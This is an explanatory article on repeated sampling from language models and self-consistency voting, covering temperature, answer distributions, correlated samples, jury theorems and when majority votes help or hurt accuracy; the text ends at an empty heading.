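# Repeated sampling from one model as a source of independent evidence

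## What is repeated sampling, and what is it used for?

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same prompt several times and comparing the answers. A language model is a program that continues text, and most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the answers can differ from run to run. Developers commonly trust an answer that appears in nine runs out of ten more than one that appears in three. But all ten runs use the same model with the same weights, the numbers that training fixes, so a systematic error can appear in every run.

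### From a prompt to a token

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary has a fixed size, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through a single step in detail. From the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

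p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user chooses. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores and pushes probability towards the top token. A high one narrows the gaps and flattens the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal's toy example has four candidate tokens, the possible next moves of a customer-support program, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

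| Next move | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask to clarify | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The ranking is the same in every column. What changes is how often a lower-ranked token gets through.

To draw a token, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. It then generates a pseudo-random number in that interval and picks the token whose stretch contains it. At a temperature of 1, the number 0.70 falls just past the first token's stretch, so the software picks "escalate case". The software adds that token to the text and the model computes new scores for the next one, so one unlikely draw early on can change all the text that follows. Many systems also exclude the least likely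 tokens before drawing.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software usually treats a temperature of zero as greedy decoding. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, greedy decoding produces boring, repetitive text, which is why most models sample instead. In sampling, only the draw is random. Under controlled conditions, the same text produces the same scores every time, so a second run is a new draw from the same probabilities.

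### From tokens to answers

Current models usually write out some reasoning before they answer. This reasoning chain can take a vast number of forms: with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of just twenty tokens. Two long chains will seldom match word for word, yet they may well end in the same answer. The object of interest is therefore the answer distribution, the probability of each final answer once all the chains that lead to it have been added together. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write it as a sum:

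m(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

The probability of answer a given prompt x is the sum, over every possible chain z, of the probability of that chain multiplied by the probability that a follows it.

The sum matters because the most probable chain may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose the most probable chain has a probability of 10% and ends in 40, while six other chains, at 5% each, end in 25. Then 25 has a probability of at least 30%. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example with these two answers, from Google's PaLM-540B. The question described a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asked for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct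 answer, 25, by different routes.

Counting answers requires first deciding which outputs give the same answer. This is fairly easy for multiple-choice questions and mathematics. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats two responses as equal if they pick the same option or if their final values are mathematically equivalent, whatever the reasoning behind them. Free text is harder. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group two answers together when each implies the other, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". A language model or a smaller classifier makes this judgement. In a similar grouping step, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs the model to ignore hedges, so "I guess Paris" is grouped with the flat statement that the capital is Paris, and the count doesn't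 reflect any doubt in the wording.

These rules can understate agreement between samples if they are too strict, or overstate it if they are too loose. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The grouping step treated these as different answers, so the model looked unsure even though its answers were consistent. Grouping computer programs is harder, as Arzhantsev and colleagues point out, because two programs can implement the same algorithm with different names and structure.

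Once the answers are grouped, the most frequent one is called the majority answer, even if it makes up less than half of the samples (many papers say "plurality" for this reason). The mode is the answer with the highest probability in the answer distribution, and the majority answer settles on it as more samples are drawn. The agreement share is the fraction of samples that give the majority answer. With N samples, it ranges from 1/N, when every answer is different, to 1.

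The agreement share can be misleadingly high when there are few samples or few answer options. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, notes that on four-option questions the share stays at about one quarter or higher even when the answers are random. Small samples also bias the share upwards. For yes-or-no questions, Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, proves that the observed disagreement is on average too low, by as much as 1/√(2πn) for n samples. For example, a model that is equally likely to answer yes or no will have an average agreement share of about 62% over ten samples, because one answer usually comes out ahead by chance.

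### Self-consistency on one question

Self-consistency is the decoding method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022: sample several reasoning chains and return the majority answer. Take this question: a teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pens and gives 2 pens to each of 23 pupils; how many pens are left? The prompt asks the model to reason before answering, and the software runs it ten times at a temperature above zero. Ten invented samples might look like this:

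| Sample | Reasoning chain, in brief | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 60, 23 × 2 = 46, 60 − 46 | 14 |
| 2 | 60 pens would serve 30 pupils; 7 pairs of pens remain | 14 pens |
| 3 | One pen per pupil: 60 − 23 | 37 |
| 4 | 60 − 46 | 14 |
| 5 | 5 × 12 taken as 50, then 50 − 46 | 4 |
| 6 | 60 − 46 | fourteen |
| 7 | One pen per pupil: 60 − 23 | 37 |
| 8 | 60 − 46, with a slip in the tens | 24 |
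| 9 | 40 pens to 20 pupils, 6 pens to the other 3 | 14 |
| 10 | 60 − 46 | 14 |

The software then extracts the final answers and discards the chains. It counts "14 pens" and "fourteen" as 14, which gives six votes for 14, two for 37 and one each for 4 and 24. The method returns 14, with an agreement share of 0.6. Every vote has equal weight, so a chain that reached 14 through two errors that cancelled out would count as much as a sound one.

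Wang and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. For arithmetic, they put eight worked examples in the prompt, drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and took the first number after the words "The answer is" as each sample's answer. The method needs more computation but no training, second model or answer key. It raised PaLM-540B's score on a set of grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

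### What people use agreement for

The vote was the first use. The agreement share has since found others:

- Self-consistency uses agreement to choose an answer, and Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counts it among the simplest and most widely used ways to spend extra computation on reasoning.
- Wang and colleagues also proposed the agreement share as a confidence score, having found that it rose with accuracy on their word problems.
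- A system can abstain, declining to answer when too few samples agree.
- A cheap model can handle the questions on which its samples agree and pass the rest to a stronger, more expensive one.
- Hallucination detectors flag an answer as suspect when fresh samples contradict it, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes one such check as ready to serve as a safety gate in medical workflows.
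- Developers who have language models grade other systems' work may poll one model several times, as if it were a panel of judges, and accept the verdict on which the runs concur.

Most of these make a decision by comparing the share to a threshold. One gate that Bahuguna tested draws eight samples, accepts their majority answer if at least three quarters of them agree, and otherwise takes a vote over 64. The gate uses agreement in place of checking the answer.

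### The case for trusting agreement

When a problem has one right answer, every valid chain of reasoning ends there, so a valid chain about the pens ends at 14 whichever route it takes. A chain can go wrong by misreading the question, dropping a digit or stopping too early, and each mistake leads to a different number. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning, even when it is diverse, tends to agree on its final answer more than incorrect reasoning does. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same intuition, describing wrong paths as diverse and their errors as random. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sets out and then disputes a related argument based on the model's uncertainty: a model that is unsure will give different answers on different samples, so a steady answer is evidence that the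 answer is correct.

Voting over repeated samples does not require a model that is usually right. The correct answer only has to be more probable than any single wrong answer. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) expresses this as a margin, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. If the margin is positive, the correct answer is the mode, and a vote over enough samples will select it. For example, if a model is right only 30% of the time but its errors are spread widely enough over different answers, the correct answer can still win nearly every vote.

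Two questions with invented probabilities show how much that "if" matters. The first is a long multiplication, 3,847 × 6,296. Suppose the model reaches the correct total, 24,220,712, in 30% of samples, and the other 70% are spread evenly over fourteen wrong totals because the model can slip at any of the many carrying steps. Two independent samples agree on the correct total with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and on some wrong total with probability 14 × 0.05², or 3.5%. So when two samples match, they are correct 72% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample.

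Now suppose the model is asked for the average speed of a cyclist who rides 30 km to a village at 10 km/h and returns at 30 km/h. The whole trip is 60 km and takes four hours, so the answer is 15 km/h. It is easy to average the two speeds instead and get 20 km/h. Suppose the model answers 15 in 30% of samples, 20 in 50%, and each of four other values in 5%.

| | Multiplication | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
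| One sample is right | 30% | 30% |
| Probability of the commonest wrong answer | 5% | 50% |
| Right, if two samples match | 72% | 26% |
| Right, if three samples match | 94% | 18% |
| Answer on which the vote settles | correct | wrong |

The model is equally accurate on both questions, but each further matching sample makes the shared answer more likely to be correct on the multiplication and less likely on the cyclist. Li and Long call this kind of voting a "mode amplifier" because extra samples favor whichever answer the model gives most often. Althoubi also distinguishes errors that spread out, which a vote can discard, from errors that concentrate on one value, which it accepts. The share of samples that agree doesn't distinguish the two cases either. With many samples it approaches 30% on the multiplication and 50% on the cyclist, so anyone ranking the two answers by agreement would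 put more trust in the wrong one.

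## In what sense are samples from one model independent?

Trust in majorities has a mathematical basis in a theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns groups that vote between two options, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states its two premises in modern form. The first is that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is above one half. The second is that voters are right or wrong independently, meaning that learning one of them is right doesn't change the probability that another is. If both premises hold, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 100%.

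Such voters behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each is right 70% of the time, about 70% of a very large group will be right, which is a safe majority. Even three such voters produce a correct majority 78% of the time, and 25 do so about 98% of the time.

Repeated samples from one model may not be independent in the sense the theorem requires, even though no run has access to the other runs' answers. A secret ballot likewise stops voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their votes will still be correlated if something else influences several of them, such as a misleading witness, a shared way of framing the problem or even the heat in the courtroom. Samples from one model share the prompt and all the weights.

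### One question and many questions

If the question, weights, prompt and settings are fixed, each run is a new draw from the same answer distribution, which gives the right answer with some probability p. If p is 0.3, the next sample has a 30% chance of being right, whether the last ten were all right or all wrong. This is conditional independence, and it holds almost by construction. It fails if later samples can build on earlier ones, for instance in one continuous chat, or if the provider changes the model between runs.

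The user, however, doesn't know p, which differs from question to question, and the first sample gives evidence about which kind of question this is. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, with p = 0.9 on three quarters of them and p = 0.1 on the rest, the hard ones, and nothing in the wording shows which is which. Its mean accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, so a single sample has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the user looks up the answer to one question and finds that the first sample was wrong, the question is probably hard, because three quarters of all wrong samples come from hard questions. The chance that a second sample is wrong then rises to 70%.

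Samples from one model are independent given the question but correlated across questions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, explain this by the model's competence on each problem, which all the samples for that problem share. The correlation within one problem should therefore be near zero, while the correlation over a whole test set can be large. The correlation over the whole set is the relevant one for someone deciding how far to trust an agreed answer, because they don't know how competent the model is on their question.

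### How many votes the samples are worth

The correlation follows directly from how much p varies. Score a right sample as 1 and a wrong one as 0. On a question with probability p, two samples are both right with probability p². Over all questions, the probability that both are right is the mean of p², whereas two independent voters with mean accuracy m would both be right with probability m². The difference between the mean of p² and m² is the variance of p. Dividing it by m(1 − m), the variance of a single sample's score, gives the correlation:

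r = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

In the example, p lies 0.2 above the mean on three quarters of the questions and 0.6 below it on the rest. Its variance is 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6², or 0.12. Since m(1 − m) is 0.21, r is about 0.57. r would be 0 if the model were equally likely to get every question right, and 1 if it always got some questions right and always got the others wrong.

Survey statisticians have long had a correction for this kind of data, since ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten people from ten households. With independent voters, the share of right answers among n votes has a variance of m(1 − m)/n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r, a factor that statisticians call the design effect. Dividing n by the factor gives the number of independent votes whose average would be equally noisy:

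effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r. With an r of 0.57, no number of samples is worth more than about 1.75 independent votes.

| Samples per question | Effective votes | Majority right, samples from the model | Majority right, independent voters of 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 1.40 | 74% | 78% |
| 5 | 1.52 | 75% | 84% |
| 25 | 1.70 | 75% | 98% |
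| No limit | 1.75 | 75% | 100% |

With more samples, the accuracy of the model's majority vote rises by five percentage points and then levels off. The vote settles on the right answer to the easy questions, which make up three quarters of the set, and on the wrong answer to the hard ones.

Even when all 25 samples agree, the answer is wrong 25% of the time. The chance that they are all right on an easy question is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, and the chance that they are all wrong on a hard question is the same. Easy questions outnumber hard ones three to one, so a quarter of unanimous answers are wrong. Among 25 independent voters of 70% accuracy, a unanimous error would be more than a billion times rarer than a unanimous right answer. The first few samples provide nearly all the information. One sample is right 70% of the time, two matching samples 74% and three matching samples 75%. A split of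 22 to 3 is as reliable as 25 to 0, because both make it practically certain that the model gives one answer 90% of the time, leaving uncertain only whether that answer is right.

The effective number of votes describes averages, and it can be badly misleading about majorities. Consider a second model that is always right on four sevenths of the questions and right 30% of the time on the others. It has the same mean accuracy as the first model (70%), the same r (0.57) and the same ceiling (1.75 votes). But the accuracy of its majority vote falls towards 57% as samples are added, because the majority settles on the wrong answer on the other three sevenths of the questions. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals from language models, makes the general point that a majority's accuracy also depends on how often all three members of a trio are right, which the correlations between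 pairs of voters don't determine.

Predicting the majority's accuracy from r requires a further assumption about how p is distributed. Yu and colleagues use a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instead approximates the number of right votes with a bell curve. For a mean of 70% and an r of 0.57, either assumption predicts that the majority's accuracy levels off at about 72%, which is three points too low for the first model and fifteen too high for the second. Both calculations also assume two options. With more options, an answer can win with less than half of the votes, so Yu and colleagues treat the two-option figure as a lower bound.

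### Measured correlations

The invented r of 0.57 is fairly typical. Yu and colleagues sampled models from three families on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found that 32 samples gave 96% to 98% of the ceiling on effective votes. The formula then implies that r was between 0.4 and 0.7, which puts the ceiling at roughly two votes. To save computation, they also estimated r from four samples per question and used it to choose how many to draw. The resulting votes kept 96% to 103% of the accuracy of a 32-sample vote.

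The value of r depends on the test set as much as on the model's weights, so a high r isn't necessarily a fault in the model. Mixing very easy questions with impossible ones raises it. If a model always answers 90% of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others, r is 1 and sampling a question more than once adds no information, even though the model is 90% accurate.

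*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) has the most useful measurements for developers who use a model as a judge. Seven open-weight models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, judged whether a response to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated each of 250 items ten times at a temperature of 0.7, under each of three prompts. On the 150 items with about equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the correlation r was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Under the fitted statistical model, no number of ratings on these items would be worth more than two independent ones. Across all the settings, including a harder set of items, the highest limit was 3.13. At the median correlation, a researcher who treated the ten ratings as independent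 would calculate a standard error about 2.7 times too small.

Wrongly assuming that ratings are independent also distorts estimates of the judge's error rate. Statisticians can estimate this rate without human labels from the pattern of a judge's repeated ratings, and the usual method assumes that these ratings are independent once the true label is fixed. Zhang and Martinez applied this method to the same data, in 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set. It underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42, and its 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrongly accepted responses never contained the value from human labels. The underestimate is expected because, if ratings are independent, ten matching verdicts suggest that the judge rarely errs. A version with one extra parameter for the correlation between ratings did much better, and on the balanced items its 95% intervals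 contained the true value about 90% of the time. But it needs at least five ratings per item, and without labels it has to assume that the judge accepts right responses more often than wrong ones.

In *Unanimously Bullish* the correlation between errors was even higher, at 0.96, so three calls were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority of three independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. The actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, practically the same as a single call.

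### Jurors who see the same evidence

Long before anyone sampled a language model, theorists of juries and elections studied how correlated voters can be before Condorcet's theorem fails. In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2017) reports that Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if the average covariance between voters is small enough. Pivato extends the result to many other voting rules, provided that the average covariance shrinks as the electorate grows. That condition is plausible in a large society, where most pairs of voters have little contact, but it fails for repeated samples from one model. In the two-option example, every pair of samples has a covariance of 0.12, so the average stays at 0.12 however many samples are drawn.

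Ladha published another version in 1993 that fits language models better. In this version, the voters are independent draws with the same probability of being right, and that probability is itself random. Pivato interprets the random probability as a common source of information. For a language model, it is the p of a randomly chosen question.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) changes the causal assumptions behind the theorem. In Condorcet's version, the truth influences each vote directly, as if every juror had a private clue. In a real courtroom, the truth shapes one body of evidence and all the jurors respond to it, so their votes are independent given the evidence but not given the truth. If an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and hears that the first ten jurors voted to acquit, the observer will conclude that the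 evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too.

Adding jurors averages out the differences in how they read the evidence, but the evidence stays the same. The majority's accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose the evidence misleads in a quarter of cases, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and each juror has a 90% chance of reading it as an ideal observer would. The limit is then 75%, and the figures match the two-option example at every jury size. Dietrich and List also calculate how confident a court should be after a unanimous verdict. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, that confidence also levels off at 75% here. A court that convicts only above 95% could then never convict anyone, however many jurors agree.

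Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, generalize from evidence to every common cause of the votes. They treat votes as independent given the "problem", which is the true answer together with everything that influences more than one voter. For example, a team of doctors may all rely on the same pregnancy test, which happens to give a false negative. They prove that if voters are right with probability p on easy problems and 1 − p on hard ones, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of easy problems as the group grows, which is 75% in the example. The result requires the two probabilities to sum to 1, and they warn that otherwise larger groups can do worse even when most problems are easy. The model that is always right on four sevenths of the questions is one such case.

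Samples are independent given the question, but Condorcet's theorem requires competence as well as independence, and both must hold at once. In the example, samples on a known hard question are independent, but each is right only 10% of the time. If the question is picked at random, each sample is right 70% of the time, but the samples are no longer independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and finds that realistic decisions almost never satisfy both premises under the same description.

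Ludwig Wittgenstein describes this kind of mistake in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A person who is unsure when a train leaves tries to check by calling the timetable page to mind, which Wittgenstein compares to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true. Identical copies have an r of 1, so the second copy adds nothing. Samples from a language model vary, so they are more like copies with printing faults. Comparing several copies helps a reader recover the printed text, which accounts for the rise from 70% to 75%, but it doesn't check whether the report is true.

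Repeated sampling is in one respect worse than a jury with shared evidence, because jurors have different minds. The evidence in the question about the cyclist's average speed isn't misleading, so a jury of careful people would approach 100% accuracy on it. If a model gets it wrong in most samples, the error comes from how the model handles the question, and every further sample uses the same weights.

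### Do wrong samples agree more than independent draws would?

If samples are independent given the question, then the question's answer distribution should fully explain how strongly they agree, even when they agree on a wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, using runs of 32 or 50 samples per question. For each run whose majority answer was wrong, they estimated the answer distribution from the model's other runs on the same question, so that no run helped to predict itself. They then simulated independent draws from that distribution, kept the simulated runs that also ended in a wrong majority, and compared the agreement shares of the real and simulated runs.

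Coverage is the simulated agreement divided by the real agreement. A coverage of 1 means that independent draws from a fixed preference reproduce all the agreement on wrong answers. Below 1, the real samples agreed more than such draws would.

The new samples came from five open-weight models: Qwen3.5 with 9 billion and 122 billion parameters, Qwen3.8 with 27 billion, and Gemma 4 with 26 billion and 31 billion. Each model answered every question in four runs of 32 samples, with one prompt and a temperature of 0.7. The two question sets were GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and a selection from AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Coverage was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten combinations of model and test. The excess over 1 comes from estimating preferences on only three runs. Artificial data that were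 independent by design, analysed in the same way, gave the same excess to within 0.01.

Converted back into agreement shares, Zhang and colleagues' figures for Gemma 4 31B on GPQA-Diamond imply that the model's wrong majorities held about 93% of the votes on average. Majorities simulated with independent draws held the same share. If the wrong votes had been spread evenly over the wrong options, the figure would have been about 42%. So the model tends to favour one wrong answer per question, and independent draws are enough to produce near-unanimous errors. The decomposition does not show where this preference comes from. Zhang and colleagues caution that real draws may not be strictly independent, but their open-weight results show little sign of dependence.

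The results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and its smaller versions, mini and nano, were different. Coverage was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA-Diamond and only 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME, so the samples agreed on wrong answers more than the simulation predicted. Accuracy doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3.5 122B was right in 22% of its AIME samples, within the 12% to 38% range of the GPT-4.1 models, and its coverage was 1.04.

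But the researchers took the GPT-4.1 samples from Ding's public data, which came from 53 people on a graduate course who each wrote their own prompts. The files don't include the temperature or the model snapshot. Because all the GPT-4.1 results come from this mixed collection and all the open-weight results from the uniform procedure, the study can't separate the effect of model family from that of sampling protocol.

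The protocol looks like the more probable cause. A new prompt means a new answer distribution. If one person's prompt mostly leads to one wrong answer and another person's prompt mostly leads to a different one, pooling their runs gives a flatter preference than either prompt produced, and the simulation will then predict too little agreement. Several details fit this explanation:

- On each test, coverage was lowest for GPT-4.1 mini without a request for step-by-step reasoning, for which the data contain almost seven runs per question. The other GPT-4.1 results rest on about two and a half.
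- Zhang and colleagues compared the majority answers of GPT-4.1 mini in two batches of runs. Even when at least 98% of the samples in a GPQA-Diamond run agreed, the other batch had a different majority answer 17% of the time. Fifty fresh draws from the same distribution would almost never do that.
- When they let the preference vary from run to run in the simulation, coverage on AIME rose to between 1.4 and 2.1.

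The last of these is weaker support than it may seem, because a simulation that overshoots this far could account for almost any discrepancy. Several runs of GPT-4.1 with a single fixed prompt would settle the question, but the study did not include any.

That gap, whatever its cause, is small compared with the effect of differences between questions. GPT-4.1 answered correctly in 47% of its samples on GPQA-Diamond. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if the model had this accuracy on every question, a vote of 50 samples would be wrong in 0.6% of runs. In the real data, 52% of the majorities were wrong. Giving each question its own accuracy raised the predicted rate to 46%.

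## When does a majority vote raise accuracy?

With enough samples, a majority vote selects the model's most probable answer, so it helps on a question only if that answer is correct. In the multiplication example, a 30% probability of the correct answer was enough because the errors were spread over fourteen wrong totals.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, call a question easy if a majority vote over unlimited samples would give the correct answer, and difficult if it would give a wrong one. On one difficult fact-checking question, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer in 34% of calls and the same wrong answer in 56%, so taking a majority vote over many calls would reduce accuracy from 34% to nearly zero.

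### How many samples the vote needs

The speed at which the vote settles depends mainly on the gap between the mode and its closest rival. Score each sample +1 if it gives the mode, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 if it gives anything else. The average score is d, the difference between the two probabilities. The rival draws level or wins only if the total over n samples is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random numbers can stray from its expected value, then gives

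P(rival level with or ahead of the mode) ≤ exp(−n d² / 2)

*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) applies this bound to each rival answer and adds the results to cover all of them. Because the gap d is squared, halving it quadruples the number of samples needed.

The question about the cyclist's average speed has a gap of 0.2, since the model answers 20 km/h in 50% of samples and 15 km/h in 30%. The bound is then exp(−0.02n):

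| Samples | Bound on the chance that 15 ties with or beats 20 | Actual chance, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 29% |
| 50 | 37% | 6% |
| 100 | 14% | 1% |
| 150 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 231 | 1% | 0.03% |

The correct answer to this question is 15, so the table shows how quickly a vote gets rid of it.

The bound is conservative because it depends only on d and n. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also give a sharper bound that uses the two probabilities themselves. For 100 samples and the same gap of 0.2, it limits the rival's chance to 13% if the probabilities are 60% and 40%, but to 0.4% if they are 30% and 10%. In the second case most samples go to neither answer, so the difference between their counts varies less. For the multiplication, summing the sharper bound over all fourteen rivals shows that 66 samples are enough to bring the chance of a wrong or tied vote below 1%.

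### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Voting improves accuracy on questions whose mode is right and reduces it on the others, but the two effects need not happen at the same speed. Suppose that each question has two options, and that the model is right with probability 0.85 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half:

| Votes | Questions with p = 0.85 | Questions with p = 0.4 | All questions |
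|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 63.0% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Increasing the number of votes from one to three raises accuracy by 8.9 points on the easy questions and lowers it by 4.8 points on the hard ones. Going from three to five raises it by another 3.4 points on the easy questions and lowers it by another 3.5 on the hard ones. Beyond five, more votes barely improve accuracy on the easy questions but continue to reduce it on the hard ones.

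The algebra behind this is short. Chen and colleagues show that adding two votes to an odd number n changes the accuracy on a question by an amount proportional to

(2p − 1) · [p(1 − p)]^((n+1)/2)

with a constant that depends only on n. The product p(1 − p) is 0.1275 on the easy questions and 0.24 on the hard ones, so with every further pair of votes the gain shrinks relative to the loss by a factor of 0.53. In general, questions with p close to one half take longest to settle. If those are the hard ones, as here, accuracy can rise first and fall later. If they are the easy ones, it can do the reverse, which Chen and colleagues found in simulations with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.1. They also derive a formula for the best number of votes. In the example above it gives about four, which fits the near-tie between three and five.

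The rise and fall also occurs in real data. On 500 fact-checking questions with four options each, the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo first rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000. The same happened on a set of high-school physics questions. The model is now old, but the argument depends only on a suitable mixture of questions.

According to *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), a developer who has an answer key can start to check for such a mixture by recording whether each of two responses per question is right. This gives estimates of the mean of p and the mean of p², which determine the correlation across questions but only narrow down the effect of voting. For a mean accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.57, as in the earlier example, the accuracy of a three-vote majority could be anywhere from 66% to 77%, and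 that of an unlimited vote anywhere from 52% to 88%. With those figures, taking a hundred votes instead of three would risk a much larger loss of accuracy for a larger possible gain.

### The original gains

The early experiments with self-consistency came out strongly on the favorable side. Wang and colleagues compared a vote over 40 samples with greedy decoding, averaging the vote's accuracy over ten runs. The results below are for GSM8K, whose answers are numbers, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts:

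| Model (2022 or earlier) | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

Voting did not lower average accuracy for any model on any of the arithmetic, commonsense or symbolic benchmarks tested. The gains were larger on GSM8K than on StrategyQA, as the mode condition would suggest, because wrong answers to a numerical problem can be spread over many values, while a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Voting did not help where a model had almost no ability. For example, UL2-20B scored 0% at joining the last letters of four words, with or without voting.

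The measured gain from voting depends on whether the baseline is greedy decoding or a single sample. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, UL2-20B scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one sample and 25.3% with a vote over ten. Voting gained 5.6 points over a single sample, but 3.9 of those only made up for the accuracy lost by not decoding greedily. Wang and colleagues noted that accuracy levels off quickly in most cases as samples are added, and suggested starting with five or ten.

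### Average gains and individual losses

A majority vote can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna measured this on all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond with two small models from 2024, drawing 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Mean accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
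| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Bahuguna counts voting as having lowered accuracy on a question when the vote is less likely to be right than a single sample. For example, if a model gives the correct answer in 20% of samples and one wrong answer in 60%, a single sample is right 20% of the time and a vote over 64 samples almost never is. The figure is therefore close to a count of the questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong, and a high count is unsurprising for a model that is right about a third of the time. The figure also gives a drop from 2% to zero the same weight as a drop of 47 points.

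The mode condition also explains how the average could rise, with a few large gains outweighing many smaller losses. Voting can lower accuracy on a question by at most 50 percentage points, because a correct answer that isn't the mode has a probability of at most one half. It can raise accuracy by up to 70 points when the correct answer is the mode with a probability of only 30%.

Bahuguna set aside 151 of the questions to test predictions fixed in advance. On these, voting lowered Qwen's accuracy on 60.3% of questions and left its average at 31.8%. Llama's average still rose, from 25.2% to 30.5%, though its single-sample accuracy was no better than guessing among four options. Qwen's average stayed within about half a point for every number of votes, without the rise and fall that Chen and colleagues describe, even though the questions varied greatly in difficulty. A mixture of easy and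 hard questions can produce a rise and fall, depending on the proportions.

#### Can a gate tell when to vote?

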